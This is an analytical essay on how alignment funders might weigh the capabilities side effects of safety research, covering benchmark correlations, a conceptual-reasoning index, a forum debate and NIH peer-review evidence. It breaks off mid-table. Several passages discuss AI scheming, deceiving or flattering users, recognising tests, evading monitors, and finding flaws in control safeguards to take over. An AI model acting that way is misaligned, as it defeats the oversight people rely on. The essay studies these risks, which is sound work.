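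Correlations based on only a few models can be very misleading. The same team at first found what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Results from a new safety method tested on half a dozen models are therefore weak evidence of any trend.

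The range of models tested also affects the correlation. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises correlations. The wide range of model sizes in *Safetywashing* probably had a similar effect. A funder who wants to compare today's best models needs a much narrower sample, but little data is available for one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of leading models rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

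There may not be a single safety score to plot on the chart. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and found that many of the benchmarks that correlated weakly with capabilities also correlated weakly with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests. A method can therefore be above the line for jailbreaks and below it for sycophancy, which an average of the two would hide.

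### From finished models to a single project

These correlations compare finished models that differ in size, training data, developer and much else, so they don't isolate the effect of one project, which is what a funder wants to know. In the results from Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral Large had similar scores on a hard science test, 47 and 44 per cent. But on a scale where 1 means completing none of a set of harmful tasks, Nova Pro scored 0.75 and Mistral Large 0.24. Something other than general capability must account for most of that gap. Safety training is an obvious candidate, but the comparison doesn't show which method was responsible.

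To measure a project's effect, researchers have to apply its method to a copy of a model and test both the original and the copy for safety and capabilities. The comparison of InstructGPT with a GPT-3 of the same size came close to this. Such a test is a good condition for a grant, but it gives an answer only after the work is done. Before then, a funder can check how scores on the proposal's chosen measure have changed across past models. If a team promises a higher TruthfulQA score, the funder should ask how much of the increase the next ordinary model would bring anyway.

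A high correlation between safety scores and capabilities may mean that capabilities progress is solving the problem, in which case a safety project on it will have little counterfactual effect. It may instead mean that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, as BBQ accuracy seems to, and that the real problem still needs work and a better test.

Safety research itself may also have produced the trend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers why one dimension accounts for about half the variation in capability scores. A single underlying ability might govern them all, or developers might be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. The second explanation could also apply to safety. If the companies that spend most on training also spend most on safety, their models will lead on both, and the chart will look the same as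 if capability had made them safe. In that case, a funder who cut safety research because safety seemed to be improving on its own would be cutting the work that produced the improvement.

Trends can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first scored worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but even larger models scored better. Extrapolating from the early results would therefore have given the wrong prediction.

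Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities does not guarantee that a benchmark is good. A useless benchmark that scored each model by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero.

A low correlation also doesn't show that other people won't use the research to improve capabilities. The work on induction heads explained how existing models learn from the text they are given, without making any of them more capable. Testing those models before and after the paper came out would have found no capabilities externality. Within months, Fu and colleagues had used the idea to design H3, and the gain showed up in their own models' scores.

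## Whether useful capabilities can be advanced selectively

Even if a funder could measure exactly how much a safety project adds to capabilities, the harm would also depend on how soon someone else would have made the same advance. People who think funders worry too much about capabilities externalities often argue that others would soon have produced most of these gains anyway.

### How many other people would have found it

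In 2023, Charlie Steiner guessed that effectively only about ten of the 300,000 or so people working on AI were working on the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence. One person can make more difference when fewer people are working on a problem. If all 300,000 did interchangeable work, one more person working for a year would bring the field's results forward by less than two minutes.

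Steiner counted about 50 robustness papers at a leading conference, so one good paper among them adds about a week's worth of that subfield's output. If only ten people do the relevant kind of work, an eleventh person working for a year would bring results forward by about five weeks.

Five weeks is a lot for one person, but it would bring dangerous AI five weeks closer only if everyone were waiting for better robustness. Steiner also based his guess of ten on the observation that most AI research wasn't aimed at very powerful AI. That has become less true as companies spend billions of dollars a year trying to build such AI and use AI agents as extra researchers. More researchers are probably working on each topic now, at least on the topics those companies care about.

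A commenter who helped build a dataset for testing AI systems on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, holds the opposite view. This commenter ("the defender" from here on) thinks AI companies already work so hard on general skills, such as programming and AI research, that outsiders can hardly add anything. The defender thinks outsiders who work on those skills would mostly be wasting their time, and considers this a stronger objection to the work than its side effects.

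Both views can be right, because they concern different skills. Thousands of people are trying to make models better programmers, but hardly anyone outside alignment was trying to train language models on human judgements when Christiano began. A funder therefore has to count the people who would have found the particular result (*r* in the V model), and the size of the whole field is a poor guide to that number.

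### A proposal to improve judgement first

The best current test of whether a useful capability can be advanced selectively is a project to improve how AI systems reason about questions with no checkable answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call this skill conceptual reasoning in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. It covers questions such as whether a plan for governing AI would work or whether an argument about the aims of future systems is sound. Experiments and proofs can't settle these questions, so people have to weigh arguments.

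Cooper argues that work on AI risk involves so many questions of this kind because much of it concerns systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious comparison, and because people may have to get some decisions right the first time. Models tend to be worse at conceptual reasoning than at mathematics or programming because companies train them mainly where data is plentiful and feedback is reliable.

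In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny explain why this gap could be dangerous. They think people may eventually have to let AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other risks, and making strategic decisions. If so, they want the first systems given this job to be only slightly more capable than it requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee and control. Such systems could still be very productive, since one no cleverer than the best human experts might run more than 30 times faster.

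A system can be excellent at AI research and still lack the judgement to run a safety programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the programme requires a score of 100 in conceptual reasoning, and that this score normally lags general capability by 20 points. People then have to wait for a system with a general capability of 120. If someone raises conceptual reasoning by 10 points at every level of general capability, a system at 110 can do the job. The aim is to hand the programme over to a less dangerous system, even if the work also makes that system arrive slightly sooner.

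The proposal is meant to relieve time pressure, which a sympathetic summary of the argument illustrates with a rough example. A responsible company has three months before a rival's AI starts to improve itself rapidly, and it needs the equivalent of 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress to deal with the danger. The work would have to go 100 to 500 times faster than usual. If people checked all of it, AI might speed it up only about tenfold, so the company would have to trust its AI systems' judgement.

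A Redwood Research post describes a rushed handover to AI systems as hugely risky and strongly prefers having more time. Given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, it puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90 per cent. That figure is a guess, and it depends mostly on the "good start", which assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately.

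### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues published an index in August 2026 that combines three benchmarks to track whether models are getting better at conceptual reasoning. Random guessing scores 0, and the highest possible score is 100.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Items | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a position as experts rated them | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
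| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that don't contradict one another | 567 consistency checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions in decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

LMCA avoids the need for agreed answers by testing how well a model rates the quality of an argument rather than the truth of its conclusion. Epoch AI explains that the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the average expert rating, multiplied by 100. The experts don't always agree, so even a perfect judge would score only about 85. The maximum score for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

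ACCoRD tests, for example, whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, which can't be right. DTBench's questions are about what someone should do when their choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose, as when an AI system decides whether to cooperate with a copy of itself. According to Epoch AI, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of these questions.

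Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Claude Fable 5 had already answered 98 per cent of the decision theory questions correctly, so models mostly have room to improve at judging arguments and staying consistent. The team loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling on LMCA about a year later.

One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments in LMCA. Where more than one expert rated an argument, the experts agreed with each other much better than models agreed with them. Some of the experts rated about 50 arguments independently, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. The ratings were done carefully, but a high score still means agreement with a few like-minded researchers about what makes a good argument.

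Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Epoch AI found that its index of general capability has also risen steadily at the frontier, by 14 points a year since September 2024. Because both have risen together, the scores don't show that anyone has improved conceptual reasoning selectively. The shared trend may even suggest that ordinary progress will deliver the skill anyway, which would make the project's benefit partly redundant.

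The two kinds of score rank models slightly differently. Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks but not on this index. But the evidence from Fable 5 is weak, because it refused some questions and the team used Opus 5's answers instead.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* comes closer to a real test because its team changed one model instead of comparing many. They trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the expert ratings in LMCA. On arguments the model hadn't seen, training with a few hundred rated arguments closed about half the gap between its original performance and that of the much stronger Opus 4.8. On one split of the data, the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after it, and to 0.053 when training ran four times as long.

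Most of the gain came from learning to reject bad arguments. Before training, the model gave 29 per cent of the worthless AI-written arguments a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, but afterwards it scored none of them that high. The improvement remained when the team reworded the arguments, so the model hadn't simply memorised their wording.

The experiment is good evidence that outsiders can improve this skill with few resources. It doesn't show whether the improvement was selective, because the team reported no scores on unrelated skills such as programming. Recognising a bad argument is also much easier than thinking of a good one.

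### Whether alignment and AI research need the same skills

One critic of such projects doubts, in a 2026 forum post, that anyone can improve conceptual reasoning without speeding up AI research in general. Current systems have poor judgement, handle messy ideas badly and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. These faults hold back both alignment research and the search for better AI designs. The critic suspects that inventing a new architecture, or a way for models to keep learning after training, depends mainly on conceptual reasoning.

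The critic points to some evidence of transfer: training models on logic problems has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The defender, who admits to not being an expert, replies that training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over very far at smaller scales. The defender accepts some large exceptions, including training on enormous amounts of varied text and training models to follow instructions. But capabilities researchers often tell the defender that the philosophy datasets he or she proposes are too distant from what users want to help much.

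The defender also mentions that some older Claude models, when reasoning about decision theory, would occasionally write that one action was better "because 0>1". The defender doesn't remember those models making such wild mistakes about mathematics elsewhere. The models could do arithmetic but didn't always apply it when the subject was unfamiliar, so a few examples might have been enough to fix the problem. Fixing it would have improved their decision theory without improving their arithmetic.

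The defender thinks a company that wanted creative AI researchers would train them on problems with checkable answers rather than on philosophy, even though philosophy and inventing new AI methods might seem to draw on the same creativity. On a mathematics problem, a model can make a billion attempts and a computer can reward the one that contains a clever new idea. In philosophy, nobody can reliably pick out that attempt, so training is more likely to reward confusion.

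This argument works well for generating ideas but less well for choosing between them. Africa expects the value of people with good research taste to rise sharply as AI makes alignment projects easy to carry out, and the same reasoning applies to capabilities research. An AI that is good at spotting the flaw in an argument about AI risk might also spot the flaw in a plan for an expensive training run. Capabilities researchers need this help less, though, because they can often test an idea on a small model first.

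The overlap also depends on which part of alignment research someone wants to speed up. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects companies' automated capabilities researchers to be good at running alignment experiments too, so outsiders who work on that skill would be joining an already very large effort. Designing the measurements is often the hardest part of experimental work, and he groups it with conceptual research because AI companies could automate the rest of experimental work without automating this part.

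Another commenter on the critic's post thought that AI with a human's philosophical ability would help very little in finding the next equivalent of attention, the mechanism behind Transformers. That seems right for moral philosophy, but less obviously right for the broader ability to reason well without feedback, which is what the critic fears.

### Step-by-step prompting and the spread of techniques

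A project can also speed up capabilities by showing other people a method. The critic's main example is prompting a model to think step by step, which worked on many subjects and led companies to train models to reason at length before answering. It had looked like a harmless way to draw out more careful thought, and someone might have used it to improve a model's work in philosophy.

Epoch AI reports that since OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models in September 2024, the best of them have improved by 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Reasoning accounts for only part of the difference, because companies have also put much of their best work into those models. Researchers are still extending the idea. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains models to reason in continuous steps, made of numbers instead of words, without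 anyone supplying the steps. If this worked in leading models, it would remove the readable reasoning that safety monitors rely on.

It is harder to say how much of this happened because of the prompt. For generations, teachers have told pupils to show their working, so someone would surely have tried it on a language model soon. The example shows that a simple technique can spread from one subject to every other, but it doesn't show that keeping it secret would have delayed reasoning models by much.

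The defender agrees that techniques usually spread and prefers to build datasets. One suggestion is to record philosophers' discussions. Another is to write philosophy questions and grading instructions for an existing method in which one AI grades another's answers. A company that wanted to train better chip designers would have little use for either.

Some techniques might also be more useful for philosophy than for anything else. When a computer can check an answer, a company will normally train on that check instead of on an AI's opinion of the answer. Better ways of training on AI opinions should therefore help mostly with work that a computer can't check, such as philosophy. But that also includes a great deal of commercial work, such as writing reports and advising managers, and the defender thinks many people will be exploring these methods anyway.

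The distinction between datasets and techniques is sensible but hard to maintain. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a notice for prospective research fellows on the project, says that much of the work is creating datasets or trying out ideas for training. Others can also learn from a dataset's success without seeing its contents. If a few hundred expert ratings are enough to make a model a much better judge of philosophy, a company may pay for a few hundred ratings of research proposals.

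The company would learn that training on human ratings works with very little data on a subject where people might have expected it to fail. The method itself wouldn't be new to the company, since it has been standard since InstructGPT. The finding would be useful, but much less so than the discovery of reasoning models.

### Plans that need time, and systems that need trust

Bringing powerful AI closer also harms people who need time to carry out their plans before it arrives. The critic mentions campaigning for a pause, raising money for new alignment methods, and developing technology to verify how companies use their computing power. If 500 people work on such plans and a project brings dangerous AI one week closer, they lose about ten years of work between them. If others would have caused nine-tenths of that speed-up anyway, the project is responsible for only about one of those years.

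Someone objected that the same project would add AI workers, which could do enough safety research before the deadline to more than replace what the people had lost. The critic accepts that AI could make up much of the loss, but not in politics. Access to AI from six months in the future would help AI companies a lot, but it wouldn't make it much easier for staff in the US Congress to pass a bill. The two sides disagree about which plans will matter. Someone who expects safety to come from legislation should mind losing the week more than someone who expects it to come from AI researchers.

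Better AI reasoning might also improve the political debate over a pause. The critic expects companies to have the best systems and to use them to argue against one. The defender would train AI to assess whether a pause is justified rather than to campaign for one, which should help whichever side is right, provided people listen to the assessment.

The critic also objects that a lack of trust in AI will hold people back before a lack of AI skill does. Current models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them, and the critic expects conceptual skill to come with general capability anyway. If a future AI could do excellent alignment research but nobody could trust it to try, more skill would not help. The critic thinks work on alignment itself, or on stopping models from recognising tests, would be just as useful and less risky.

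The defender thinks existing models are aligned enough that making them more skilled also makes them more useful for alignment research. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was, even though the improvement came mostly from ordinary capabilities work. The defender expects similar work to make models more helpful with conceptual research, as long as they stay about as well aligned as they are now.

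This reply holds when AI is an assistant whose work people read and correct. It doesn't cover the handover Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind, in which nobody has time to read most of the work. So there is a reasonable case for the project over the next year or two, but its largest promised benefit depends on someone else solving the problem of trust.

### Skills that make misaligned systems more dangerous

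In the forum post *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (November 2026) argues that poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what makes current AI safe, an objection that doesn't depend on timelines. On this view, today's systems are already somewhat misaligned but don't think clearly enough about their own aims to turn them into a plan. Better conceptual reasoning would help them work out what they want and notice that people would try to stop them.

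The people proposing the project called this "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", as williawa quotes them, but they expected conceptual reasoning to speed up safety work more than scheming.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different systems. Supporters of the project compare the system at handover with and without the project, and this comparison favours their case. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the system's conceptual score at handover is 100 either way, but the project lowers its general capability from 120 to 110, which should make it worse at hiding its reasoning and evading safeguards.

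But people will use many systems before the handover. At a general capability of 100, the project raises the conceptual score from 80 to 90. If williawa is right, the system that scores 90 is more likely to scheme, and people get less useful work out of it before it becomes too dangerous to use. The project then has to make the handover safe enough to justify the extra danger beforehand.

Selective advancement also has to change what companies do. If a company keeps training until a fixed date instead of stopping once its systems have enough judgement, it would hand over research to a system as generally capable as it would otherwise have been, but with better conceptual reasoning and perhaps more inclination to scheme. If the company never hands over research, the need for people to check the work will limit how much gets done, so the better reasoning will bring less benefit while the added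 danger remains.

The defender worries much less about a small gain in programming or AI research than about skills that would help an AI take over but are far from anything companies want to sell. One example is finding flaws in the safeguards that people use to control AI. Hardly anyone is trying to improve these skills, so an outsider could make a large difference and couldn't argue that others would have done the same work anyway.

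This makes a dataset about AI strategy riskier than one about ethics, although both teach conceptual reasoning. Learning to judge arguments about the moral status of animals is unlikely to help a system get past its safeguards, but learning to judge plans for controlling AI might. Alignment researchers also want help with judging those plans more than with any other skill. The same skill could help a company's leaders or a government seize power illegitimately, even if the system did exactly what they intended.

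### Easy, overlapping and redundant at once

The critic accuses supporters of such projects of combining three claims that don't fit together:

- Outsiders can easily improve the skills that alignment research needs.
- Those skills overlap with general capabilities.
- AI companies have already found all the easy ways to improve general capabilities.

If the first two are true, outsiders have an easy way to improve general capabilities, which the third says doesn't exist.

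The defender answers with an analogy to Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of them could probably make language models much better at Ainu by writing down a lot of it. Debating ethics in Ainu overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, but nobody would expect the new text to make models much better at debating in English. The text would add the knowledge of Ainu that models lacked, and the companies already had the rest of what models need to debate ethics in Ainu.

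The answer depends on how large the overlap is. Suppose a project raises conceptual reasoning by 10 points, and each point adds 0.03 points to general capability on Epoch AI's index. The side effect is 0.3 points, or about eight days of progress at 14 points a year. A company could easily have missed such a small gain or decided it wasn't worth pursuing. The three claims are therefore consistent if the third means that no easy *large* gains remain.

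If each point added 0.3 instead, the side effect would be 3 points, or about 11 weeks. Companies that spend billions on such gains would have overlooked a cheap way to get one, and the critic would be right. Both 0.03 and 0.3 are invented, and nobody has published a measurement that a funder could use to judge which is closer to the truth.

Supporters also can't assume that companies would have noticed. Several alignment researchers assumed this about RLHF before ChatGPT and were wrong. There are more companies now, with more money and AI to help them search, so they probably miss less. But "someone would have done it by now" is weak evidence about a skill that few customers have asked for.

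### What would change people's minds

The critic has said that it would count against the objection if someone sped up a narrow capability in language models without a more general mechanism that others could use elsewhere.

Almost nothing could pass this test if it were taken literally. Even the Ainu speaker relies on training models with more text, which works for any language and most other subjects. But every AI company already knows that, so the speaker reveals nothing new to them. Under a fairer test, a project would fail only if it revealed a mechanism that companies aren't already using. The judge trained on LMCA would probably pass.

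The defender was less specific about what would count against the project, and said the decision to work on it didn't depend much on how far training transfers between subjects. Evidence about scheming should matter more, since the project's supporters agree with williawa that scheming is the greater danger. They would have to reconsider if models with better conceptual reasoning turned out to scheme more and improve less as safety researchers.

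Someone could test much of this by extending the judge experiment: train one copy of a model on expert ratings, leave another unchanged, and compare them on programming, AI research, finding flaws in safeguards, and tests for hidden aims. A large gain in AI research would support the critic. A gain only in finding flaws in safeguards would confirm the defender's own fear, and more scheming would support williawa.

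Good results from a small model would be only partly reassuring. If williawa is right, the danger appears once a system reasons well enough to understand its own aims, and a model with 27 billion parameters may not reason nearly that well. A larger model might pass the tests for hidden aims because it recognised the tests.

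## Rules of thumb and how well research value has been predicted

Funders of alignment research can't wait for experiments like these, because they accept and reject proposals all year round. They would have to choose even if they had no usable rules, so their choices are weak evidence for the forum asker's conclusion that they have some.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has panels of scientists score the applications it receives. It relied on these scores for decades before anyone tested on a large scale whether better scores led to better research. Danielle Li and Leila Agha did so in 2015, when the NIH's budget was about $30 billion a year, and found that the scores did contain some information about how good the research would be.

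A charity can spend years backing alignment projects that do harm by bringing dangerous AI closer, because the harm doesn't reduce its funds. A company that kept backing bad products would run out of money. The charity may even look successful, since projects that speed up capabilities tend to have impressive results.

We can therefore infer very little about how well funders choose from the fact that they choose. It is more useful to look at the rules alignment researchers have proposed, and then at how well people have predicted the value of research in fields where someone compared the predictions with the outcomes.

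### Worst cases and what goes on inside a model

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) doubts that anyone can reliably sort research by its effects, and recommends sorting it by two features of the work itself.

One rule of thumb is to check whether the research focuses on the worst case. Most machine-learning research improves how models perform on average, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may happen only when a model expects to get away with it. Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally, all software engineers would build in security from the start, but in practice software is seldom very secure unless some team makes security its main job. Companies are likewise under pressure to accept worse model behaviour in rare cases in return for better behaviour in ordinary ones.

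The other feature is an effort to understand a model's cognition (what goes on inside it) as well as its behaviour. Ngo thinks favouring all scientific study of deep learning would be too broad, because studies of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, would mostly help people design better optimisers. He thinks machine learning today resembles psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied only what animals and people did. Psychologists found that they couldn't explain language that way. Ngo expects studying only behaviour to fall short for AI too, because nobody can work out a system's aims from its behaviour alone.

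He combines the two features in a table and gives an example for each combination:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

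AI control means keeping a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal parts to find out how it computes its answers, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Ngo uses "alignment research" for work near the bottom right and "capabilities research" for work near the top left. He admits that each field's exact position is a matter of opinion.

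Research near the bottom right can still advance capabilities. Mechanistic interpretability work on induction heads gave Fu and colleagues the idea for H3. Research in the corner itself may also advance capabilities. Ngo mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept its agent foundations work secret because it thought the work might speed up capabilities.

Worst-case research is also hard to do well, because rare failures are difficult to study and people who attack a model to find its faults will miss those that only a cleverer attacker could find. A funder who follows the rule may therefore fund many projects that have the right focus but produce no results.

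A reviewer of Ngo's post liked the rule but wanted to replace "worst case" with "robust". A fragile method is good enough if people can fix the system after each failure, but a robust one is needed when even one failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer also wanted research to cover the human side, since people are often confused about what they want an AI to do.

The reviewer accepted that research with the favoured features usually helps capabilities too. The argument for favouring them is that research without them is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. If that is right, the rule is more useful to a funder for rejecting proposals than for approving them.

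### Measuring the side effects

The researchers who plotted image classifiers against a trend line in 2022 proposed a different rule, that anyone who claims progress on safety should measure how the method affects general capabilities. They also listed capabilities that safety researchers should avoid improving, including reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. The list leaves out specialised uses such as climate modelling.

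This rule can divide what looks like a single topic. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Only accuracy is a general capability, so a funder could pay for work on the other two. The MASK results support this division, because models trained with more computation were more accurate but less honest.

The rule also predicted the effects of RLHF well. Some months before ChatGPT came out, the rule's proponents warned that training models on ratings of usefulness would make them more capable, because people prefer smarter models, though InstructGPT's results were already public by then.

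Their advice to teach models ethics instead looks less secure. They reasoned that ethical theories contain little that would help with general tasks. But Ren and colleagues later found that more capable chat models also score higher on the ETHICS benchmark, so a team could report a much better ethics score just by switching to a stronger model.

A strict ban on the listed areas would also rule out some useful work, such as making safety monitors more efficient, since efficiency is on the list. It would also have excluded self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. People developed it to advance capabilities, but it made models more robust and better at judging their own uncertainty. The proponents knew about this case and allowed that a capabilities advance might someday be worth making for the sake of safety, but they saw no need for it while so many safety topics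 didn't advance capabilities.

They also rejected a more extreme version of their own argument. Customers are more willing to use a product they think is safe, so even research that only improves safety might bring in money and hasten dangerous AI. The proponents thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. Anyone who refused to accept even that small effect would also have to stop talking about the dangers of AI, since that attracts investors too.

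The main problem for funders is that the measurement comes only after the work is done, and until then they have only the list.

### Judging by the researcher's aim

A commenter on Ngo's post preferred a simpler definition, under which research is alignment research if the researcher's main goal is to find out how to make AI aligned, and capabilities research if it is to make AI more capable. The commenter thought goals were easier to judge than long-term effects or a position in Ngo's table, because people usually say what their goals are. The definition also served as advice, since the commenter wanted people who spend their days designing a training run that will produce AGI to spend them asking whether the resulting system would be aligned.

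Ngo replied with some awkward cases. Many interpretability researchers mainly want to understand how neural networks work, which is neither an alignment goal nor a capabilities goal. Someone who trains a leading model to study its alignment has an alignment goal, and Ngo would bet that some people who scale up models at Anthropic see their work this way.

Ngo's main example was Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who he thinks has done more for alignment than almost anyone. Under the commenter's definition, someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. Ngo knows from talking to Olah that he cares about alignment, but doesn't know how much of Olah's motivation is simple curiosity and doubts that anyone could measure it.

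Ngo's larger worry was that a rule based on motives would reward membership of a group. Grants would go to applicants who knew the right things to say, and researchers would judge strangers' papers by how close the strangers were to the AI safety community. He expected this to produce factions. He also expected worse research, because curiosity about a subject seems to have driven many of the greatest breakthroughs, including Darwin's and Newton's. He would rather an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares about AI going well but finds networks dull. Someone who replied took the opposite view, arguing that people who want their work to be useful choose more useful problems.

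The commenter agreed that grantmakers should go by whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment, whatever the applicant intends. Grantmakers still have to judge this in advance. Another participant in the discussion considered Olah's work close to irrelevant to alignment, or about as relevant as the work of top capabilities researchers.

A researcher's aims affect what happens to a result. Someone who cares about alignment is more likely to help other alignment researchers use a method, and may drop a project that turns out to mainly help capabilities. But companies turned RLHF into a product even though Christiano's alignment aims were about as clear as anyone's.

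### Three rules and one lie detector

The imaginary lie detector, which an alignment group built and a chatbot company also wanted, shows where these rules disagree.

| Rule | Verdict on the detector | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer worst cases and cognition | In favour | Designing it only for ordinary mistakes |
| Measure the effect on general capabilities | In favour | Training a model on its scores and making it more capable |
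| Go by the researcher's aim | In favour | Having the chatbot company build the same tool |

All three rules favour the alignment group's project, but they give different results if the company builds an identical detector. The rule about aims counts against the company's project. The measurement is unchanged because the tool is the same. Ngo's rule gives a mixed result because the company would be studying what goes on inside a model to improve the model's average answer.

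The second rule can produce contradictory results. Goodfire's training with probes passes the rule's measurement because it barely changed the model's scores on standard tests. But the training also makes a chatbot more helpful, because it makes fewer things up, and helpfulness is on the rule's list of things to avoid.

None of the rules accounts for what the funder does after the detector is built. In the earlier example, paying for tests by alignment users turned the detector from harmful to beneficial, but all three rules give the same answer with or without those tests. They also leave out whether somebody else would have built the detector anyway. Steiner's question about who else would like to use a result partly addresses this and is easy to ask.

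### Peer review at the National Institutes of Health

Nobody has checked any of these rules against a record of alignment projects and their effects. Medical research has a much better record.

Li and Agha studied 137,215 of the main research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Reviewers had judged each application on its significance, approach, innovation, investigator and working environment. Each application received a percentile score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents.

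Reviewers might simply have given good scores to famous scientists, who would have published a lot anyway, so Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year. They also adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants, experience and institution. Grants with scores about 10 points worse still had 15 per cent fewer citations and produced 7 per cent fewer papers. They also produced 22 per cent fewer papers in the top 0.1 per cent by citations, so the reviewers had some ability to spot exceptional work.

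Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, came to a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant that ended up in the top half for citations would have had a 58 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 50 per cent if the NIH had chosen at random. Seventeen per cent of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations.

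The two results are consistent because a real difference between averages can be tiny compared with the differences between individual grants. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each one-point improvement in score corresponded to about 9.6 more citations, so grants with a score of 5 would receive about 96 more citations on average than grants with a score of 15. But individual grants vary around the average with a standard deviation of roughly 600. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 270 citations between two groups of ten grants, which would hide the effect of the score, but only about 27 between two groups of 1,000.

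The NIH funds thousands of grants, so it can benefit from a weak signal. An alignment funder that makes 20 grants a year could not tell from its own results whether its reviewers had this much skill, even if it had a measure of success as simple as citations.

Both analyses covered only funded grants, so they don't show how the rejected applications would have turned out. Reviewers may be much better at recognising hopeless proposals than at ranking good ones. Fang and colleagues say there is general agreement that peer review can distinguish sound applications from seriously flawed ones.

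They suggest that reviewers identify the best fifth of applications and that winners are then chosen from these at random or according to the agency's priorities. *Research Funding* also argues for a modified lottery. For alignment grants, harmful projects would need to be removed before the lottery, because a random draw is as likely to pick them as any others.

A lottery would make the applicants who lost the draw a control group, an advantage that matters more in alignment than in medicine. The funder could find out how many of them did the work anyway with other money, and how many saw someone else publish the same result. It could then directly estimate how often its grants change anything, which it now has to guess.

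### Useful work that had another aim

The forum asker conceded that much past progress came from directions that seemed unrelated to the final solution. The best-known figures on this come from a 1976 study of medicine by Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps. They concluded that 41 per cent of the articles essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim when the research was done, and that 62 per cent reported basic research. If alignment worked the same way, a funder who supported only projects with an alignment aim would miss much of the important research.

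Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat the study using advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, and concluded that the original, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then used citation databases to trace the research behind five advances, and found that between 2 and 21 per cent of it was basic. They warned against making too much of these percentages, because the new method had serious limitations.

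Even if the figure of 41 per cent were correct, it wouldn't justify funding research at random. Suppose 1,000 articles were essential to some set of advances, and 410 of them had no clinical aim. If scientists had published 100,000 articles without a clinical aim and 20,000 with one, about 0.4 per cent of the articles without a clinical aim would have been essential, compared with about 3 per cent of those with one. Comroe and Dripps started from the successes, so they could not calculate these rates. Their work supports the weaker conclusion that some important results will come from people who weren't looking for them.

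### Rating ideas before and after the experiments

Citations take years to accumulate, but AI researchers can often test an idea within months. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) used this short turnaround in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* to test how well experts can judge a research idea before anyone has tried it.

The study started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by human researchers and others by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had already rated all the ideas. The team then recruited 43 researchers, gave each of them one idea at random, and had them each spend about 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiment but not the method. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

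The table shows the average ratings out of 10, and the correlation between an idea's rating before the work and its rating afterwards.

| Rating | Source of ideas | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 19 human | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
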